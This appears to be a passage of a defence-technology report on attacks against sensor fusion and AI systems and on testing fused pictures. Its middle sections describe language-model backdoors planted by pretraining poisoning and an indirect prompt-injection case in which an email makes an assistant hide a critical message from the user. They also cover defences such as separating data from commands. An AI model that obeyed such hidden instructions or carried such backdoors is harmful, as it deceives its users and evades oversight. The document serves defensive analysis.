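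*Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan, 2026) inserted matching false camera and laser data into 400 recorded street scenes and deceived a fusion model in 85.5% of attempts. Khan simulated the effect of the false signals without building the equipment to produce them, so the result does not show how hard the attack would be to carry out on a road. *SoK* (Khan, 2026), a review of 48 studies, found little real-world testing and no defences that took account of consistency between a vehicle's sensors.

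Adding a sensor may not help much if the model hardly uses it. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five fusion designs with eight ways of altering the camera image and three ways of altering the radar data. Even moderate changes to the camera image severely reduced performance, because the designs relied mainly on the camera. In the maritime study, by contrast, each sensor had its own detector, and the checks compared the detectors' results afterwards. This loses some detail but makes disagreements between sensors visible.

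### Vehicles that share what they detect

Connected vehicles can warn one another about objects hidden behind a lorry or a corner. They usually share feature maps, which are grids of numbers that a neural network computes from sensor data. But a vehicle that sends false data can change what nearby vehicles perceive.

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) studies attacks that slightly shift a real car's reported position in the shared data instead of inventing a car. For example, false data could make a car in the next lane appear to drift sideways by 5 cm in each of ten successive updates over one second. The total shift would be only half a metre, but the tracker would give the car a sideways speed of 0.5 metres per second, and the prediction software would predict that it will move another 2 m in the next four seconds. The victim's vehicle would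 then brake to avoid a lane change that isn't happening.

In driving simulations, attacks of this kind caused unnecessary braking in 75% of scenarios. Attacks that hid a real car's approach increased the risk of a collision in 40%. Existing defences detected fewer than 13% of the attacks because they look for large discrepancies. One flags a conflict only when it covers about 2.7 square metres, and moving a car by a metre leaves the old and new outlines mostly overlapping. Another averages differences over about 140,000 grid locations, and the attack changes about 50 of them.

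The researchers' defence examines only the objects that could affect the victim's driving. It detected 58% to 84% of the attacks with a false alarm rate of 5%. If that rate applied to every update, a car with ten updates a second would get a false alarm about every two seconds, so the software would need to wait for a pattern of alarms before acting. Authentication doesn't help, because the attacker's vehicle has a valid identity. An ally's compromised radar would pose the same problem on a military network.

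### Poisoned documents and language models

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a few poisoned documents can harm a language model that learns from a very large amount of text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), and gave the larger models proportionally more text. The models learned from the poisoned documents to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

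With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked in models of every size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or pieces of words, out of 260 billion for the largest model:

poisoned share = 420,000 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016%

For the smallest model, the share was 0.0035%, more than 20 times as large, yet the effect was similar. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in fine-tuning, the training that adapts a finished model to a task.

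This finding matters for military analysis because armed forces use commercial models, which are trained largely on public text. A huge training set does not by itself dilute an attack. But Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish and switching languages, and did not establish whether a backdoor survives the further training that turns a model into an assistant. Making a model omit one type of unit from intelligence summaries would be more complicated and might take more documents. The experiments also did not cover image models, so the 250-document figure cannot be used to estimate how many mislabelled photographs could corrupt a launcher detector.

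Later work has partly answered the question about further training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out commands on a computer. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts with one kind of trigger and 10.5% with another. It scored about the same as a clean model on ordinary capability tests. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the weaker trigger, it issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts. Souly and colleagues needed only a tenth as many documents for a much stronger effect.

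The effect of model size is also unsettled. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, larger models were more vulnerable. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, used poisoned text to make models prefer one company over its rival. Later instruction training left about 40% of the effect in their smallest model but less than 15% in one with 709 million parameters. The two studies may differ because a general preference comes up in ordinary training examples, which can overwrite it, while a trigger almost never appears in them.

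Other results show that the number of poisoned documents isn't the only factor. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found in fine-tuning experiments that 500 poisoned examples became less effective as the researchers added clean data, but 1,500 still worked alongside 400,000 clean ones. One model learned nothing from 15,000 poisoned examples, even without clean data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poisoning depends on its size and how far its training has progressed. A military buyer therefore shouldn't assume that a model is safe if its training data contains fewer than 250 poisoned documents.

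### Hidden instructions in outside data

Attackers can use hidden instructions to manipulate a model without access to its training. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 leading models of late 2025. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

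In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contained instructions for the assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user received a normal-looking summary with the most important item missing. The same method could hide a sighting that the sensors recorded correctly from an analyst who asks a model for urgent patrol reports.

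The competitors could see the conversation and knew which action to cause, while real attackers usually know less. The researchers therefore treat the success rates as an upper limit for attacks with a single message. But successes kept rising in proportion to attempts, so repeated attempts help an attacker. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance and the attempts are independent, 200 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Developers have since released newer models, which need their own tests.

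Planted documents can also mislead a model without giving it any commands. Many systems answer questions by retrieving relevant documents from a database. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a review, cites an experiment in which attacks of this kind succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted documents for each question. Five false sighting reports could similarly mislead a system answering an analyst's question about a particular ship, which is another reason to link each answer to its source reports.

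### Which defences help

Developers can control training data by recording its provenance, limiting who can change labels and preferring trusted sources to anonymous web pages. Filtering out poisoned documents is harder. If an attacker gets 5,000 of them into a collection and a filter catches 95%, 250 remain. Hu and colleagues found that their most effective documents looked like ordinary prose, which gives a filter little to detect. If an attacker tried to plant comments across the web, standard processing would remove most of them, but Graf and colleagues estimated that about 0.13% of the pages that developers collect would still carry them into training data.

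An armed force has more control over the data it adds in fine-tuning, but it needs to be careful with analysts' corrections. If analysts approve wrong labels because they defer to the software, and developers train the next version on those approvals, the model will learn its own mistakes. Finch, an employee of a security vendor, writes in the opinion article *Securing Artificial Intelligence is Vital to New Command, Control Network* that the US defence authorisation act for 2026 includes provisions on securing AI models and their training data.

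Separating data from commands is the most direct defence against hidden instructions. Telling a model to ignore commands in documents helps only as long as the model complies. Dziemian and colleagues cite 2025 research in which attackers who adapted their methods got past defences previously reported to have stopped every attack. A stronger design uses two models. The first reads the outside text but can only fill in fixed fields such as time, place and ship type. The second can take actions but sees only those fields. Software rejects anything else, as the guard between two networks does. A hidden instruction can still make the first model enter a wrong ship type, but it can't reach the second model as a command. However, any important information that doesn't fit a field is lost.

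Limited permissions reduce the damage when other defences fail. A model that summarises reports doesn't need permission to delete them, change their priority or send messages. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents in isolated environments and requiring human confirmation for risky commands, which would work whatever the trigger was. But permissions can't stop a model from leaving out a report, and human confirmation doesn't help if the person never sees it. Ordinary software can help by comparing the summary with the search results. If a search returns 40 reports and the summary cites 37, the display should list the other three.

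Checking one model against another works better when the two fail on different inputs. Suppose a crafted image has a 5% chance of fooling each of two models. If their failures are independent, the chance that it fools both is 0.25%. If half the images that fool the first also fool the second, the chance is 2.5%. In the competition, some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several developers' models, but 95 attacks that succeeded on the open Qwen model worked on none of the closed models. A second model is therefore worth having, especially if it comes from another developer and was trained on different data. A different kind of evidence, such as a radar measurement of the ship's length, is usually a better check on an image label than another image model.

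When a check fails, the port could switch to a fallback mode that still shows tracks and original images but hides the model's labels, ranks inspections by fixed rules and sends difficult cases to people. If it suspects poisoning, it could return to a model trained before the suspect data arrived, provided its records show which data went into each version. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* recommends that vehicles estimate each sensor's reliability during use and adapt when one becomes unreliable. But FusionRipper made the filter reject the one sensor that was right, so it is safer to start by increasing a suspect source's stated error than by dropping the source.

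An attacker may also trigger a fallback to overload the reviewers, so the port needs to decide beforehand which cases they will examine first and which can wait.

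## Testing the combined picture before relying on it

Testers should start with the decision the combined picture has to support, because a mistake that is harmless for one decision can be fatal for another. If an army uses the picture to decide whether artillery can safely fire through a piece of airspace, the worst error is a helicopter missing from the picture, because a shell could hit it. If the army uses the same picture to choose which aircraft to shoot down, the worst error is a friendly helicopter labeled as hostile.

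The testers next need ground truth, an independent record of what was there. They can attach a satellite-navigation logger to each aircraft and collect the data after it lands. The loggers must not supply data to the combined picture. If the software uses the aircraft's GPS broadcasts and the testers check its output against the same broadcasts, the comparison will not reveal GPS errors, because both will contain them. A test that includes GPS spoofing needs a different reference, such as a tracking radar at a surveyed position.

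The testers then score the combined picture and the best single sensor on the same flights. If fusion does no better than that sensor, the army has accepted the risks of joining its networks for little benefit. Finally, they repeat the test with sensors that are missing, delayed, misaligned or compromised to send false data. They should set the pass marks before they start, because seeing the results could easily tempt them to lower the standard.

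### What to measure

Suppose 40 aircraft are flying over a training range. The display shows 46 tracks, and 36 of the aircraft have at least one track. The loggers show that five tracks are duplicates and five are false.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Share of real objects that have at least one track | 36/40 = 90% |
| False tracks | Share of tracks that match no real object | 5/46 = about 11% |
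| Duplicates | Tracks on real objects, divided by the number of objects that have a track | 41/36 = 1.14 |
| Identity errors | Share of tracked objects with a wrong label | 2/36 = about 6% |
| Delay | Time from a sensor's measurement to its appearance on the display | Usually 3 seconds, but over 12 for one report in 20 |
| Calibration | How often the true position falls inside the stated 95% region | 82%, so the stated errors are too small |

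The definitions of completeness, false tracks and duplicates come from the SIAP System Engineering Task Force's *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (2003), a Pentagon report on air defence. Stone Soup's *Track-to-truth metrics*, the manual for a free tracking program, gives the same formulas.

Suppose the best radar alone tracks 33 of the 40 aircraft, with one false track and no duplicates. If only 31 of those 33 are among the 36 aircraft on the combined display, fusion found five aircraft that the radar missed and lost two that the radar had tracked, for a net gain of three. The testers need to find out why fusion lost those two, because somebody using the radar alone would have known about both.

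Averages over time also need care. Suppose two aircraft are present for 50 quiet minutes and the picture includes both, then 40 are present for ten busy minutes and it includes only 30. A plain average over the hour gives 96% completeness. The task force weights each moment by the number of aircraft present, which gives 80%.

The task force also measures continuity, or how well each aircraft keeps its track number. If an aircraft is present for 40 minutes and the software tracks it for 30 of them under three successive numbers, the number changes twice in 30 minutes, or four times an hour. If the longest stretch under one number lasts 20 minutes, it covers half of the time the aircraft was present. These measures can reveal swapped tracks, which position checks miss.

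The task force doesn't measure delay separately because it reasons that a picture can't be complete and accurate if its data is late. That is reasonable for positions but not for identities. Software can accurately extend a track along its heading, but the track's label can stay wrong for another 90 seconds until a correction arrives.

### How one score hides an identity error

A manager might average the example's results for completeness (90%), tracks that are not false (89%) and correct identities (94%) into one score of 91%. That score is the same whether the two wrong labels mark friendly helicopters as "unknown" or "hostile", even though only the "hostile" label is likely to lead a battery that is about to fire to kill the crews.

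Overall accuracy is especially misleading when dangerous objects are rare. If one of 36 tracked aircraft is an enemy, software that labels all of them friendly gets 97% of identities right and misses the only threat. Testers should therefore publish a table comparing true identities with displayed ones and set a separate limit for each dangerous error, such as an enemy shown as friendly.

The scoring software can miss errors too. According to Stone Soup's manual, the program compares identities using the last label each track carried. If the fusion software labels a friendly jet as a missile for a minute and then corrects the label, the scoring program can count the identity as right throughout, even though an air defence crew could have fired during that minute.

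Showing that a dangerous error is rare takes many trials. If testers find no friendly aircraft labelled hostile in 3,000 independent trials, they can be about 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. Even at one in 1,000, the 41,000 coalition flights of the 2003 Iraq campaign would have included about 41 such errors. A live exercise with 40 aircraft can reveal that a system is dangerous, but it is too small to show that the system is safe.

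### Repeating the test with faulty sensors

Testers can create each fault deliberately:

| Fault | How to create it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Cut one sensor's feed without warning the operators | Whether the display marks the gap or just looks empty |
| Late | Delay one feed by four seconds, first with correct timestamps and then with false ones | Duplicates, and fast aircraft that lag behind their true positions |
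| Misaligned | Rotate one radar's bearings by 0.7 degrees | Pairs of symbols, and stated errors that stay too small |
| Dishonest | Add, move or remove aircraft in a feed that still passes its self-tests | Whether the false data spoils tracks that other sensors had right |

A reasonable pass mark is that the combined picture with one faulty sensor is no worse than the picture from the best healthy sensor alone. Five sensors with four possible faults each require 20 tests. Testing faults in two sensors at once requires another 160, so most of these tests have to be run in software.

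Research on driverless cars suggests that testing with one sensor missing can change which system looks best. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) compares ways of combining a camera with a laser scanner. BEVFusion, an established design, did well when both sensors worked, but the paper's own design did better with only the laser. A third design, UniBEV, was well ahead with only the camera, although it scored just 0.35 out of 1 for detecting objects.

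An average score can hide weaknesses. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports an average detection score of 68.5 out of 100 across 20 kinds of degraded data. The design worked very well when the sensors kept running but their data was corrupted, but it gained little when the weather degraded the camera and the laser sensor together. *MSC-Bench* (2025) covers 16 kinds of degradation and notes that fusion systems can suffer from misalignment and poor synchronisation, which don't arise with a single sensor.

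Scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) notes that benchmarks differ in how they corrupt the data and how severely, so it bases its claims on rival systems rerun under the same conditions. A buyer should ask for the same kind of comparison. These benchmarks mostly simulate bad weather and broken equipment, so a good score is weak evidence that a system can handle deliberately falsified sensor data.

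### Replay, simulation, live exercises and hostile testing

Testers have four main methods, and each can make a system look better than it is:

| Method | What it can show | How it can flatter the system |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded data | Whether a new version handles real reports better than the old one | Developers may have tuned the software on the same recordings, or chosen only known failures |
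| Simulation | Rare events and thousands of fault combinations, with perfect ground truth | The simulated errors may follow the same equations that the tracker assumes |
| Live exercise | Whether real equipment and crews cope with heat, dust and pressure | Crews may know the script, and the vendor's engineers are there to fix faults |
| Hostile testing by outsiders | Weaknesses that the builders did not think of | The outsiders may get too little time, or may have to leave some systems alone |

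NORAD's Pathfinder replay used a recording that the testers already knew contained a gyrocopter. Recordings also omit anything that filters removed before storage, and they can't show how operators would have reacted to a better display.

Hiles, Matoušek and colleagues (2025), in *Stone Soup*, tested trackers on simulated data and recorded aircraft broadcasts, and published the code so others could repeat the work. Testing on both is useful because a tracker that does well only in simulation may depend on unrealistic assumptions. But recorded broadcasts leave out every aircraft that wasn't broadcasting, so testing on them can't measure how well a system finds aircraft that are trying to hide.

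Ground truth can be incomplete in live exercises. The SIAP task force warned that testers may be unable to count false tracks if airliners are passing through the area, because a track that matches no logger could be either an error or an airliner without a logger. The report suggests comparing different units' pictures when ground truth is missing. This can expose disagreements but will miss a mistake that every unit has copied.

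The task force concluded that no single method was enough, and that simulations usually need checking against live tests or real hardware. A practical schedule would be to replay recordings after every software update, simulate combinations of faults, and use live exercises to check the simulation. Outsiders should attack the system before anyone relies on it and again after major changes.

GAO has recommended that the Pentagon involve testers early, test repeatedly and use digital twins, which are detailed software copies of real equipment. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the audit's 13 recommendations and partly agreed with five. GAO has since warned that the rush to field weapons could outpace the Pentagon's independent test office, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

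### The Army's 2026 exercises

Operation Condor was part of Combined Resolve 26-07, an exercise at Hohenfels in Germany. *Multi-Domain Sensor Fusion* (Vandergriff, 2026), an article for the Army, describes how the 1st Cavalry Division combined acoustic, radio, radar and infrared data where the sensors collected it, so that less data had to cross the network. One of the division's brigades used more than 400 drones across six commands.

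Leaders planned to assess the time from detection to decision, the range of early warning, the unit's own radio emissions, the network's resilience and analysts' workload. A system could do well on all of these while displaying false tracks and wrong identities. For example, faster reports of a nonexistent drone would also shorten the time from detection to decision. Vandergriff gives no results for these measures and no error rates. In *Condor Rebirth protects armored units on the modern battlefield*, Williams (2026) calls an earlier trial at Fort Hood, Texas, successful but also gives no figures.

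The brigade's training included a procedure that could produce an error rate. Soldiers located drone operators' control stations by their radio signals, then sent a drone to confirm each one by sight before attacking. If they recorded how often the drone found nothing, they could calculate the share of false detections. To count the stations they missed, they would need the opposing force's record of where it placed its stations.

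At Fort Carson, Colorado, the 4th Infantry Division has tested the NGC2 prototype in the Ivy Sting exercises. Most of the published figures count connections and come from Anduril, the lead contractor. Between the third and fourth exercises, the number of sensor types rose from 12 to 20 and the number of data feeds from 14 to more than 70, according to Breaking Defense's *Army and Marine Corps successfully shared fire mission data at recent exercise* (2026). The fourth exercise, which ended in February 2026, also connected 48 nodes from other services, mainly the Marines. The division used Marine data to fire a howitzer at a target the Marines had supplied. The number of networked artillery systems it could fire also rose from one to six, according to Defense One's *Army moves to link a full division with its next-gen C2 prototype* (2026).

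The howitzer mission shows that data can cross between two services' systems and reach a gun. The other figures measure how much the Army connected, not how accurate the combined picture was. A feed that adds only duplicates raises the count as much as one that reveals a hidden launcher.

The division also built a tool that shows the flight paths of all its aircraft on one display, so that staff can tell when it is safe to fire. Major General Ellis said they could tell pilots "with really high confidence" that the air was clear. He may be right, but the published accounts don't give the display's completeness, the figure that would justify his confidence. At the 90% completeness in the worked example, four aircraft would be missing from the display.

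Army evaluators wrote detailed reports after several events, so they may have recorded error rates. GAO's summary of one report lists progress in AI applications and in sharing data with partners, but no error rates. Improvement is also hard to measure because each Ivy Sting exercise had different goals. Repeating one fixed scenario at every exercise would solve that problem.

The larger Ivy Mass exercise in spring 2026 came closer to a controlled test. *Emulating the invisible threat* (Feeney, 2026) describes a small device that Army engineers connected to the communications cables in vehicles. It imitated the effects of jamming on satellite and mobile phone links without transmitting anything, and could repeat the same conditions. Soldiers had to work out whether they had a broken cable, a hardware fault or an enemy attack. The engineers reported the network faults they found to vendors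 and tested the fixes in a laboratory.

Because the engineers controlled the outages, they could have calculated the share that soldiers correctly recognised as jamming. Feeney instead reports that accounts of overcoming interference rose from two or three in a typical exercise to hundreds. Soldiers may have become better at noticing jamming, or there may have been more of it. The device also tests only missing or degraded data, not false data. Bailey and Walker list faster decisions and more reliable systems among the exercise's goals but don't report whether the division achieved them.

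By the end of the desert test in July, soldiers had tried more than 90 technologies. General Christopher LaNeve, the acting chief of staff, said the Army would "walk away" from anything that didn't live up to its advertising. Officials didn't name any systems they would drop, according to DefenseScoop, and the Army had already chosen the common data layer in June. The U.S. Army said NGC2 lets soldiers deal with more targets in less time, but it gave no figures, and as with Maven's exercise results, faster work doesn't show how many of the targets were right.

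### When to stop relying on the picture

American air traffic controllers already have rules for when a fused display becomes less reliable. They normally keep aircraft at least three nautical miles apart when using it. If ISR, for "increased separation required", appears beside an aircraft, the minimum rises to five miles. If TRK appears, they can no longer use the track to separate aircraft by radar and must switch to other methods, according to the FAA's *Chapter 5. Radar*. Each warning identifies the affected aircraft and has a fixed meaning, so the controller knows at once what to do differently.

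The FAA's *Section 6. Surveillance Source Use* makes the air traffic manager, or someone the manager names, responsible for deciding whether the fusion software is usable. Each facility must plan its fallback steps in advance. It should switch to a single radar if poor sensor data disrupts its work, and anyone who turns fusion off must notify senior officials. Under FAA rules, individual controllers should also provide radar services only if they are personally satisfied with the display and the equipment.

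An army or a port could adopt similar rules:

| Action | When to take it | What to tell operators |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a sensor | Repeated checks show that the picture is more accurate without it, and a trusted reference confirms the fault | Which sensor has gone, since when, and which area has lost coverage |
| Return to separate displays | The combined picture does worse than the best single sensor, or its clocks disagree and nobody knows which is right | That combined tracks are off, and how old the last ones are |
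| Withdraw automated advice | Errors exceed a limit set beforehand, a friend appears as hostile, or an update has not been tested | Which advice has gone, and which decisions now need a person |

To apply the first rule, software can continually calculate the picture with and without each sensor and compare the results with the known positions of some aircraft. If the average error is 60 m with a radar and 45 m without it, the radar is making the picture worse.

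The threshold for withdrawing the software's advice should allow for chance. Suppose the software is allowed an error rate of 1% on routine labels, and analysts check 300 labels a day. If they withdraw the advice after finding eight or more errors in a day, they will do so wrongly about one day in 80 when the true error rate is exactly 1%. If the rate rises to 4%, they will detect the problem on about nine days in ten. This allowance should not apply when the software labels a friendly aircraft hostile. One confirmed case is enough reason to stop using the software's identifications until someone finds the cause.

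A warning should tell operators what to do, for example: "Radar B off since 14:02. Ships east of the lighthouse may be missing. Check by camera before boarding." It should stay on the display until the problem is fixed, and operators should include it in the handover to the next shift. The watch on USS Gettysburg took over without knowing that the IFF system was faulty. Crews also need to practise with the separate displays, because a fallback nobody has used for a year may fail when they need it.

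Restoring the combined picture should take longer than turning it off, so that a sensor with an intermittent fault doesn't keep switching it on and off. FAA guidance on new radars is a useful model. It recommends that controllers practise tracking and identifying aircraft on a new radar for 60 days before they use it to keep aircraft apart. Facilities should then add one service at a time, 30 to 60 days apart, and a major change to the equipment may require another test flight. A combined picture could likewise run beside the old displays while testers count its errors, before anyone depends on it.
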